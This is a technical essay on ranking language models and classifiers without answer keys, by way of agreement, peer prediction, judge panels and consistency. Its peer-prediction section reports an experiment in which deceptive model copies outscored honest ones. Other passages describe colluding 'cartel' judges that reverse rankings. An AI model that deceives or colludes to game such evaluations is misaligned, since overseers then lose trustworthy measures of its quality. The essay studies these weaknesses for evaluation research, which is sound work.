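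A ranking by balanced accuracy can differ from a ranking by accuracy. In the earlier laboratory example, where 90% of the cells were diseased, the model that labelled every cell diseased was 90% accurate and the other model was 80% accurate. Their balanced accuracies are 50% and 80%, so spectral ranking would put the other model first, which may well be the order the laboratory wants.

In simulations with 100 classifiers and 600 questions, the method ranked the most accurate classifier first at least 80% of the time and in the top five more than 99% of the time. It did so even when 33 of the 100 formed what Parisi and colleagues call a cartel, a group whose predictions tend to match a shared set of answers that differs from the correct one.

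A small cartel does little harm if its pattern is weaker than the honest models' pattern, because the leading eigenvector follows the strongest pattern in the table. If the cartel's answers have nothing to do with the truth, the honest models' pattern has strength $\sum(2\pi_i-1)^2$ on balanced questions, and the cartel's has strength $\sum(2\xi_j-1)^2$, where $\xi_j$ is how accurately member $j$ follows the cartel's answers. Seven honest models with accuracies of 0.75 give a sum of $7 \times 0.25 = 1.75$. Three near-copies that follow their shared answers 95% of the time give $3 \times 0.81 = 2.43$, so they would take the top three places, ahead of all seven honest models.

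The researchers also applied the method to 17 real datasets, with 33 standard algorithms on each. Where the independence assumption roughly held, the leading pattern accounted for more than 80% of the table. On datasets where many of the algorithms did poorly, its share averaged 51%, and the second pattern accounted for another 15%. A user can calculate these shares without labels, and a low share for the leading pattern is a reason to distrust the ranking.

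### Detecting models that share mistakes

Three agreement rates cannot reveal a shared mistake, but a fourth model makes a test possible. If all mistakes are independent, then

$$c_{12}c_{34} = c_{13}c_{24} = c_{14}c_{23},$$

because each product contains every model once. Add a fourth model to the example, with an accuracy of 0.75 and independent mistakes. All three products are 0.096 if models 2 and 3 are independent too. When models 2 and 3 agree 82% of the time, the last product rises to 0.256.

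The mismatch shows that some pair agrees too much, but the pair could be models 1 and 4 or models 2 and 3. A fifth independent model can distinguish these cases, because the test on models 1, 4, 5 and either 2 or 3 passes only if models 2 and 3 are the pair that agrees too much.

*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) turns this test into a general method. It scores each pair of classifiers by adding up the mismatches in all the products that involve that pair, then groups classifiers that score highly with each other. The members of each group behave like imperfect copies of one hidden source, and only the sources make independent mistakes. Once the groups are known, methods that assume independence can estimate each classifier's accuracy.

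The method was tested on more than 100 classifiers that laboratories around the world had submitted to a contest to find mutations in DNA. Many of the classifiers shared mistakes with others, and the groups that the method found without labels resembled those found using the true labels.

Such a method needs several separate groups. If every model copies the same source, their answers look exactly like independent attempts at the truth, so the method can't tell the source from the truth. Jaffe and colleagues prove their guarantee for the pair scores for groups of equal size, and it does not apply when there are three groups or fewer. Someone comparing five models from two developers probably has too few groups.

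More recent methods account for dependence between language-model judges' ratings. One, CARE, separates true quality from influences that several judges share. In Ahn's tests, CARE did no better than a plain average with 50 items and only slightly better with full datasets. Ahn warns that AGORA inherits any bias that all the judges share.

Sampling the same model many times is not a substitute for more models. Zhang and Martinez collected ten verdicts per answer from seven open-weight models, which had to decide whether a response matched a reference answer. If any two verdicts on an item have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ verdicts carry as much information as

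$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On the evenly balanced test, correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 made the ten verdicts worth between 1.07 and 1.81. Even endless sampling could not have raised this above 2.

A method in the style of Dawid and Skene that treated verdicts as independent underestimated the models' total error in all 42 settings. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the true value. Adding one parameter for correlation between verdicts raised their coverage to 90% on the balanced test. Estimating this parameter requires at least five verdicts per item. The parameter corrects for a model's tendency to repeat itself, but not for mistakes that different models share.

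### Peer prediction

Economists designed peer prediction to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, the expert, predicts what one candidate (the target) will answer, before and after seeing the answer of another candidate (the source). The source earns

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t),$$

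where $A_s$ is the source's answer and $A_t$ the target's. If the expert raises the probability of the target's actual answer from 50% to 80%, the source earns 0.68 bits. If the expert lowers it to 20%, the source loses 1.32 bits. A source that gives the same answer to everything earns nothing, because its answer tells the expert nothing. Each candidate plays the source for every other candidate, and its score is the total.

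Logarithmic scores are highest, on average, when the forecast uses the true probabilities. If the expert assumes that sources answer honestly, an honest answer leads it to those probabilities for the target, while a false answer leads it to probabilities that would fit different evidence. A source that cannot control what the others do therefore cannot expect to gain by lying.

Qiu and colleagues prove this for models that all share the same background beliefs, and an approximate version for large, varied panels whose beliefs differ. The proof has limits as a basis for ranking. It covers only one liar among honest models. If every model swapped yes and no and the expert expected it, the scores would be just as high. The incentive affects only models that learn from the scores or try to raise them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory alone gives no reason to expect the method to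 work on ordinary models.

They therefore tested it on three sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The expert was Mistral 7B, and the 37,079 questions covered 85 subject areas. The researchers rewrote the questions to require free-form answers, and the expert saw the full reasoning as well as the conclusion. The larger models tended to score higher. This order is correct, but anyone could have guessed it from the models' sizes.

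The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.50 overall, but it varied greatly by subject.

| Subject | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science and technical subjects | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Each data point is one model's average in one subject area, so these figures mix differences between models with differences between subjects. The relationship was also positive in a separate comparison of the gaps between pairs of models. Even so, someone ranking models on general-knowledge questions would have reason to expect a misleading ranking.

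The choice of expert also affects how well the scores track correctness. In another test, on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on the source's answer, which makes good and bad sources easier to tell apart. They recommend trying several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers, so choosing an expert this way requires some labels.

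Shared mistakes distort this ranking too, because a source that makes the same mistake as the target helps the expert predict the target's answers. In the earlier three-model example, an expert who knew the true frequencies would give the models 0.25, 0.22 and 0.12 bits per question if their mistakes were independent, which ranks them correctly. With shared mistakes, the scores become 0.25, 0.49 and 0.40, and the best model is again ranked last.

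Qiu and colleagues found a similar effect with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, some of which they told to deceive. With Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored better. A much smaller expert worked better, giving mixed results only when three of the four copies were deceptive.

### A small student model as the reference

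Chen and colleagues' small student model also stands in for an answer key. A language model's score, the CAI ratio, is $s/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the share of texts on which it agrees with the student. The ratio rises with $s$, so it ranks models in the same order as $s$ does.

The abstract reports a strong positive correlation between the ratio and accuracy, which the paper calculates separately for each model across the datasets: 0.93 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4o mini, 0.81 for Llama 8B and 0.72 for Gemini. These correlations therefore don't show that the more accurate of two models has the higher ratio on a given dataset.

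The student's own ability could produce much of this pattern. If a language model is right with probability $p$, the student is right with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent and never match, they agree on a share $pq$ of the texts. Both $p$ and $q$ are high on easy datasets and low on hard ones, so agreement follows accuracy closely across datasets. Within one dataset, $q$ is the same for every candidate, so only differences in $p$ can separate them. These differences are often small, and a candidate's tendency to make the same mistakes as the student can outweigh them.

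In the selection test, the ratio chose Gemini every time, so there is no evidence that it can adapt to the task. A user with the labels the student needs could also use them to score the candidates directly.

### Models that grade one another

Models can also grade one another's answers, which avoids the need to match free text. In Apartsin and Aperstein's system, CoEval, language models write questions for a described task, answer them and grade the answers. In one check on science questions from public datasets, ranking three models by these grades gave the same order as ranking them by true accuracy. With only three models, a random ranking would match one time in six. The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama model, and most users could have guessed their order.

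In a more informative check on 13 models, a plain average of the grades had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with true accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.95 when CoEval gave more weight to judges that agreed with the rest of the panel and to questions on which the candidates' grades varied. However, the candidates ranged from GPT-4o down to a Llama model with one billion parameters, so many pairs were easy to order.

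*League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie et al., 2025) had eight models take turns setting a question and supplying a reference answer. The other seven answered it, and every model graded all the answers except its own. After five rounds of eight questions, the mathematics ranking had Spearman correlations of 0.71 to 0.74 with three public rankings. For programming, the correlations were 0.93 with LiveCodeBench and 0.81 with HumanEval. A full run cost about \$2 for mathematics and \$3 for programming. The agreement with public benchmarks is reassuring, but a user who already trusts those benchmarks for the target task would not need this method.

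Models may also give higher grades to answers from their own model family. OpenAI's models gave these answers an average of 79.9 points out of 100, and other answers 70.9. Guo and colleagues note that the OpenAI answers may simply have been better. To separate the two explanations, Apartsin and Aperstein measured the gap between a GPT judge's scores for a GPT candidate and for its rivals, then compared it with the gap in scores from other companies' judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.04 in the GPT candidate's favour on clinical questions and 0.04 against it on legal and drug-interaction questions, so they found no consistent favouritism.

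Weighting judges by agreement protects a panel from judges that are wrong in unrelated ways. When Apartsin and Aperstein added six judges that gave random grades to a panel of four, the weighted grades' correlation with the true scores stayed at 0.25, while the plain average's correlation fell from 0.24 to 0.16. They then added judges that all made the same systematic error. Once there were five of these alongside the four good judges, they received all the weight and the ranking reversed.

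## Consistent and shared errors across model families

Apartsin and Aperstein reversed a ranking by adding judges deliberately built to make the same error. Ordinary models also repeat their own mistakes and one another's. Their consistent answers are therefore less trustworthy, but these mistakes distort a ranking only if they raise some candidates' scores more than others'.

### The gap between consistency and accuracy

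Let $C$ be the share of a model's answers that are consistent and $A$ the share that are right. Both include the answers that are consistent and right, so these cancel in the subtraction:

$$C - A = w - r,$$

where $w$ is the share of answers that are consistent but wrong and $r$ the share that are inconsistent but right. The earlier formula for agreement with a majority has the same form, with "matches the majority" in place of "is consistent".

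Suppose model 1 is more accurate than model 2. Ranking by consistency puts model 2 first when

$$(w_2 - r_2) - (w_1 - r_1) > A_1 - A_2.$$

Here is an invented example.

| Model | Consistent, right | Inconsistent, right ($r$) | Consistent, wrong ($w$) | Accuracy | Consistency | Gap ($w - r$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 10% | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| B | 55% | 5% | 25% | 60% | 80% | +20 |
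| C | 35% | 15% | 15% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Ranking by consistency puts B first because the gaps of A and B differ by 30 points, more than the 20-point difference in their accuracies. It orders A and C correctly because their gaps differ by 10 points, less than the 30-point difference in their accuracies.

As with any unlabelled score, a gap of the same size for every candidate does not change the ranking, no matter how unreliable consistent answers are. But even a small difference in gaps can swap two models of almost equal accuracy. The same condition applies to graded scores such as the average majority share, with $C - A$ as the gap.

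### Consistent errors on financial questions

Zhang and colleagues measured all four kinds of answer. They took 200 questions from each of four financial datasets: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam, the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exam, and FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial tables. They altered the questions in ten ways, such as reordering the options, translating the text and adding irrelevant details, writing three variants for each. For each of their 23,170 observations, they compared a model's answer to the original question with its answers to three variants. They counted an observation as consistent if it scored 0.8 or more.

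| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 84.50% | 5.24% |
| Inconsistent | 6.81% | 3.46% |

Consistency is therefore 89.7% and accuracy 91.3%, a gap of $5.24 - 6.81 = -1.57$ points. The two are close here only because the consistent wrong answers and the inconsistent right ones nearly cancel. A model with the same accuracy that never changed its answer would have a consistency of 100%.

A filter that keeps only consistent answers would let through all of the 60% of errors that were consistent. Keeping the same number of answers at random would let through about 90% of the errors, so the consistency filter helps. It lowers the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, a cut of about a third. It also discards about a tenth of the answers, and two thirds of those discarded were right.

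The share of errors that were consistent varied between datasets.

| Dataset | Errors | Consistent errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| CMT | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 83% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors are deep-seated, because raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowers the rate of consistent errors only from 7.2% to 5.05%. Much of this stability comes from how multiple-choice answers are scored. The score is 1 if all four answers match and 0.59 if one differs, with no values in between, so every threshold from 0.6 to 1 selects the same answers. They also report that 77.7% of the consistent errors (942 of 1,213) were identical across every variant. The three multiple-choice datasets contain exactly 942 consistent errors, so this figure seems to reflect the share of consistent errors that came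 from multiple-choice questions and adds no separate evidence.

The study pools results from GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and does not test whether consistency would rank them correctly, but its results suggest that the ranking could depend on how the questions are altered. When the alteration reversed a question's meaning, 6.3% of GPT's observations were consistent errors, compared with 0.2% of Claude's. When it added true background facts, 5.3% of GPT's observations and 9.5% of Claude's were consistent errors. Unless inconsistent right answers offset these differences, consistency would overrate GPT relative to Claude on reversed questions, and Claude relative to GPT on questions with added facts.

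The two models also shared errors: both were wrong in 282 of the 4,264 combinations of question and alteration that both had faced, about six times the 45 or so expected if their errors were independent. In 159 of those 282 cases, both made a consistent error. Some of the excess is bound to come from questions that are hard for every model. Each question can also appear up to ten times, so the 282 cases come from far fewer than 282 separate questions.

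### GPT-4.1 and its smaller sibling

In data from a study by Ding, self-agreement ranks the less accurate of two models higher. Fifty-three people on a graduate course ran OpenAI models on GPQA and AIME questions and collected 265,000 sampled answers. On GPQA, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's answers to each question matched its majority answer, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1 mini. The majority answer was right on 48% of questions for GPT-4.1 and 52% for mini, so self-agreement exceeded accuracy by 41 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 30 for mini.

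The table, calculated from Ding's published rates, shows where the extra consistency came from. A majority share of 0.8 or more counts as consistent.

| GPQA answers | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent, right | 40% | 40% |
| Consistent, wrong | 37% | 22% |
| Inconsistent, right | 8% | 12% |
| Inconsistent, wrong | 15% | 26% |

Both models were consistent and right equally often. GPT-4.1's whole advantage in consistency consisted of wrong answers.

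The selection regret is only 0.04, and the accuracy difference may be chance. Nobody had recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. The self-agreement figures were again 0.89 and 0.82, but both models were 48% accurate. Self-agreement also correctly ranked the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, last of the three. Similarly, the judges' consistency followed Elo ratings overall but not among the strongest models.

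Another of Ding's experiments is more favourable to GPT-4.1. On 48 GPQA questions, shuffling the options cut mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, but GPT-4.1's only from 46% to 39%. GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across orders on 56% of questions, compared with 35% for mini. Ranking by invariance would therefore have chosen GPT-4.1, which was also more accurate once the options were shuffled. Some of mini's accuracy may have depended on the original order, though the uncertainty is large with so few questions.

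Ding found a similar pattern in three Claude models, sampled ten times on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most self-consistent, with an average majority share of 0.94, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate, at 63% against 58%, a difference of about two questions. The result is stronger for single answers. When the majority share was at least 0.8, Opus was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet 20%.

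GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the main experiment includes no models trained to reason at length before answering. The Claude models are newer and reason internally, but Ding could not control their sampling temperature. The evidence shows that the most consistent model is not always the best, but not how often this happens among current models.

### Eye charts

The widest gap between consistency and accuracy comes from a simple visual task. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested four chatbots on pictures of eye charts. Each main chart had 61 letter Es, and the chatbot had to say whether each one pointed up, down, left or right. On four of the charts, every E pointed the same way. A reply about one of these charts counted as consistent if it gave every E the same label. The table shows the results in each chatbot's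 default "Fast" mode.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistent replies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 100% | 3 points |
| Claude | 76.3% | 100% | 24 points |
| Grok | 64.1% | 98% | 34 points |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 96% | 53 points |

Accepting every model with a consistency above 95% would have included Gemini, which was wrong more often than right. Ranking the models by consistency still gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, apart from the tie between GPT and Claude. The gap between consistency and accuracy is 50 points larger for Gemini than for GPT, slightly less than the 54-point difference in their accuracies. This order may be partly luck, because the consistency scores span only four points and some settings had as few as 42 trials. The consistency test was also easy to pass, because a model wrote all 61 labels in one reply and could repeat the first label.

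Comparing the models with one another worked much better. Wasif and colleagues took the most common label for each E as a reference and measured how often each model matched it. Across the eight combinations of model and mode, this score had a Pearson correlation of 0.998 with accuracy. Each model's own answers helped form the reference, which inflates the figure a little. The comparison probably worked mainly because the models made different mistakes. When Gemini and Grok made errors in Fast mode, they mostly answered "right", while 80% of Claude's errors were "down", mostly because it misread the chart on which every E pointed up.

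### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models answering multiple-choice questions make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. For 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if wrong answers were chosen at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions have more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

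They then used a regression to separate the effects of company, architecture and accuracy. The table shows the regression's approximate predictions for different pairs of models, with other traits held at their average.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Same company, average accuracy | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Same company and architecture, average accuracy | 0.54 | not available |
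| Different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate | 0.45 | 0.74 |

Model family mattered more on Hugging Face, and accuracy mattered more on HELM. On both leaderboards, even unrelated models shared far more wrong answers than expected by chance.

Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Treating their answers as independent would in effect count one answer twice. Pairwise agreement reveals such duplicates without labels, since two models that match on nearly every question must also match on nearly every mistake.

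Other measures of overlap also depend on the models and the task. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors in numerical estimates correlated at about 0.91 between two answers from one model and 0.59 between answers from different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. That comparison may exaggerate the difference, because cautious forecasts alone can produce a high correlation. For example, forecasters who all say 50% make the same error as each other on every question.

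Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimated how strongly two models' total scores would correlate if the benchmark drew new questions. Within 12 families of related models, the average correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, with a median of 0.71. For models from different providers, the correlation was 0.50, or 0.60 when the models had similar accuracy. Similar accuracy therefore accounts for about half of the apparent family effect. These correlations include right answers as well as wrong ones, so they are not comparable with Kim and colleagues' percentages.

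Even within one model family, the error correlation can depend on how benchmarks are weighted. For five versions of a small Qwen model, the correlation was 0.89 when all questions were pooled but only 0.46 for the score used to rank the models. That score gave equal weight to two benchmarks, one with 14,042 questions and the other with 1,319. The smaller benchmark contributed about 91% of the score's sampling noise, and the models' answers were much less alike on it.

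Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of models that were next to each other on a leaderboard and came from different providers. The higher-ranked model led by more than chance could easily explain in only three pairs. When a label-free score reverses the order of two such neighbours, the mistake may be in the accuracy ranking.

### What a different family changes

A common precaution is to compare models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may help less than expected. Suppose two models judge the same false claims and accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them. If their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that both accept is

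$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Choosing the second model from a different family can lower only the part of the joint acceptance rate that contains $\rho$. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and $\rho$ is 0.36, both accept the same false claim in 9.8% of cases. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. But if the model from the other family accepts 25% of false claims, the joint rate is 9.5% even with $\rho$ at 0.26, and most of the benefit is lost.

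Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, reading each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the models' families were a poor predictor of a particular pair's rate.

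Users can detect some of these shared errors without labels by asking models about opposite claims. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, if two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, they must have shared an error. If both accept only the false claim, this method can't distinguish their error from a correct answer. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted in their written answers were false, but asking about opposite claims could prove an error rate of only 2% to 11%.

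For ranking, it matters whether some candidates share more mistakes with the reference than others do. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the reference for grading the rest. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, which received credit for repeating the reference model's mistakes. The overstatement was largest for models from the same company as the reference model or with the same architecture. Grading this way also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost credit whenever they were right and the reference was wrong.

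This can reverse a large difference in accuracy. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B judge written answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B as correct, against 67% for Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B was 41% accurate and Llama 3.1 70B was 51% accurate. Choosing by the judge's marks would have given a selection regret of about 0.10. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

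The majority answer among models can also be a poor reference. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. So the best model was right and the majority wrong on at least 6.2% of questions, and scoring against the majority would have marked those correct answers as errors.

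### Whether stronger models share more mistakes

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong option. This may be because strong models fail mostly on difficult or badly labelled questions. If the answer key is wrong, two correct models will appear to share an error.

Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy using the baseline given earlier, which is the agreement expected from independent models. They rescaled agreement above it so that 0 means baseline agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For two models with 80% accuracy on four-option questions, the baseline is 65%. If they agree 76% of the time, their similarity is $(0.76 - 0.65)/(1 - 0.65) = 0.31$. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

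The study divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy on two broad benchmarks, including in all 14 subjects of one of them. It was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole trend. But another similarity measure, which directly compares the models' probability distributions, was noisy and showed no clear trend.

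Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, may be part of the cause. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models. The similarity between one Falcon model and a Llama model was 0.04 before tuning and 0.17 after. Developers may be using similar instruction data.

Newer evidence is less uniform. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covers 62 tasks, the errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. The errors of the other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. The low correlation contradicts the simple rule that better models always fail alike, but it comes from only one pair of models.

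Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied 67 recent models from 21 providers. All of them failed together on 5.2% of open-ended mathematics questions, while a statistical model fitted to their errors predicted 2.3%. Such questions add nothing to any model's accuracy, but they raise the agreement scores of models that give the most common wrong answer.

More shared errors among strong models do not necessarily make a ranking worse. If the strong models form the majority, their shared mistakes raise their scores and help place them above weaker models. But these mistakes penalize an unusually good model that avoids them, and they mislead anyone who reads the agreement rate as an estimate of accuracy. Two models' errors raise agreement only when both give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*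 (2026) distinguishes how often both models are wrong when at least one is from how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

### Model size as a common cause

Larger models tend to be both more confident and more accurate, so confidence can correlate with accuracy across a set of candidates even if it gives no information beyond model size. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how certain eight open models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, became about the next token in ordinary text. The models' lowest average entropy had a correlation of −0.85 with the logarithm of their size, so larger models tended to be more certain.

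The study's three internal measures, including entropy, were more weakly correlated with three benchmarks. The nine correlations ranged from about −0.32 to −0.75, and only the one between entropy and a reasoning benchmark was statistically significant. Llama 3B and Llama 8B scored almost the same on an instruction-following test, yet the larger model was more certain. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only eight models. Certainty about the next token is also different from self-agreement on a question.

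Partial correlation shows how much size could explain. If $r_{CA}$ is the correlation between consistency and accuracy, and $r_{CS}$ and $r_{AS}$ are their correlations with size, the correlation with size held fixed is

$$\frac{r_{CA} - r_{CS}\,r_{AS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CS}^2)(1-r_{AS}^2)}}.$$

In an invented example, consistency has a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy and 0.85 with model size, and accuracy has a correlation of 0.90 with size. Size alone would produce a correlation of $0.85 \times 0.90 = 0.77$ between consistency and accuracy. With size held fixed, their correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.15.

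A score that mainly measures size can still be useful when developers keep their models' sizes secret. Users can look up the size of an open model, so a consistency score is worth computing for open models only if it ranks them better than size does. Few of the experiments on consistency make this comparison. For example, the 32 multimodal models that Tu and colleagues ranked came from many series, so some of the correlation they found may reflect size or general strength.

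### Training that raises consistency

Developers can also raise consistency directly. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained language models without labels by asking each question in 4 to 15 wordings. If more than half of the wordings produced the same answer, they trained the model to give that answer to every wording. They also brought the model's probabilities for the other wordings closer to those for the wordings it was most confident on.

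On average over 11 datasets, agreement between wordings rose by 11.62% and F1, a measure of accuracy, rose by 8.94%. F1 improved on nine of the 11. The training works when the majority answer is usually right, because it corrects the model's answers to the wordings that had produced errors. When the majority answer is wrong, the training makes the model give that wrong answer consistently across wordings.

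Swarm distillation, an earlier method, brings the model's probabilities for all wordings closer together, whichever answer they favour. Hejabi and colleagues cite work in which it raised consistency but lowered overall performance. In their own tests, it barely changed agreement (−0.38%) and slightly raised F1 (+1.40%), so its effects seem to depend on the experiment.

Even training that improves a model can make comparisons with other models unfair. Suppose a developer raises a model's accuracy from 65% to 70% and its consistency from 75% to 100%. A rival without this training has an accuracy of 85% and a consistency of 90%. Ranking by consistency correctly places the trained model above its earlier version, but also places it above the rival, for a selection regret of 0.15. The trained model no longer gives inconsistent answers, so the gap between its consistency and accuracy equals its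 error rate, 30 points.

This is a milder version of the mode collapse seen in segmentation models, but harder to notice because the trained model still gives different answers to different questions. Users who know that only some candidates were trained this way should not compare them by the kind of consistency that the training targeted.

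## Choosing with a small number of labels

A few labels can show whether a candidate's consistent answers are also right, which no unlabelled score can do. Labels are most useful when the candidates often disagree, because choosing the worse of two models can lower accuracy by no more than the share of questions on which they differ.

### Labelling only the disagreements

A user who only wants to know which of two models is more accurate doesn't need to label the questions on which the models give the same answer, since those questions affect both models' accuracy equally.

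Suppose two models disagree on 20% of questions and A is 5 points more accurate. If one of them is right whenever they disagree, A alone is right on 12.5% of all questions and B alone on 7.5%. Score each question 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap, 0.05, and the variance is $0.20 - 0.05^2 = 0.1975$. Over $n$ random questions, the standard error of the measured gap is $\sqrt{0.1975/n}$. The gap equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when

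$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.1975}{0.05^2} \approx 304.$$

Both models have to answer all 304 questions, but they will disagree on only about 61, and only those need labels.

This gives roughly even odds of detecting the gap, because the measured gap falls below the true one about half the time. Raising the odds to 80% takes about 620 questions and 124 labels. Small gaps require many more of both. For a gap of 2 points, even odds take about 1,900 questions and 380 labels. Adding candidates also reduces the share of labels a user can skip, since they can leave a question unlabelled only if all the candidates agree on it.

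The shortcut works for accuracy but not for every measure. F1, a common score for models that flag rare cases, is twice the number of correct flags divided by the number of items the model flagged plus the number it should have flagged. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items, four of which should be flagged. One model flags six items, and the other flags only three of those six. Only one of the three disputed items should be flagged, so the model with fewer flags is more accurate. The models agree on the other three items that should be flagged. If both flagged them, the model with fewer flags also has the higher F1, 0.86 against 0.80. If both missed them, it has the lower F1, 0 against 0.20.

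Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tested 3,200 pairs of classifiers on batches of 500 items. Labelling the items on which a pair disagreed took about 55 labels on average and, for 79% of pairs, guaranteed that the chosen classifier's F1 was within 0.01 of the better one's. Extending the guarantee to every pair raised the average to about 75 labels. The same caution applies to segmentation, because the Dice score, a standard measure of how well two outlines match, is F1 calculated over pixels.

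*Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) shows that labelling only the inputs on which two models disagree may not identify the better model for users who care most about the group that a model serves worst. For example, if model A does better at one hospital and model B at another, the better choice depends on which hospital's images are harder overall, including the images on which the models agree.

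### Fifty random labels against a likelihood score

In *Ranked from Within*, Tu and colleagues ranked multimodal models by their accuracy on 50 labelled questions and by maximum negative log-likelihood, which needs no labels. The table shows each ranking's Spearman correlation with the ranking on the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions | 50 labels | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 3,088 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
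| MMMU | 1,050 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| TextVQA | 5,000 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| ChartQA | 2,500 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The averages are almost the same, 0.79 for the labels and 0.81 for the likelihood score. The paper's main results give slightly different figures for the likelihood score, including 0.49 on MMMU. Tu and colleagues consider the likelihood score more stable, but that conclusion depends mostly on MMMU, where neither ranking is good. With 50 questions, one answer changes a model's accuracy by two percentage points, so closely matched models easily tie or swap places.

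A random labelled sample comes with a standard error, so the user can tell whether a gap between models is larger than chance would explain. These correlations do not reflect that advantage. A likelihood score has no such safeguard and could even rank the models backwards. If each label takes a minute, 50 labels take less than an hour, and it is hard to justify skipping them. The likelihood score looks more attractive for 3D scans that an expert has to outline by hand.

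### How CODA chooses what to label

Random sampling spends many labels on questions that every candidate gets right. In active model selection, a program chooses which items a person should label next, so as to find the best model with few labels. Kay and colleagues developed one such method for classifiers, CODA (consensus-driven active model selection), which works as follows:

1. Add up the models' probabilities for each item and take the most likely class as a provisional answer. Compare each model with these answers to estimate how often it mistakes one class for another, using the same kind of error table as Dawid–Skene estimation. Blend the result with a default assumption that every model is right half the time on each class.
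2. Calculate the probability that each model is the best.
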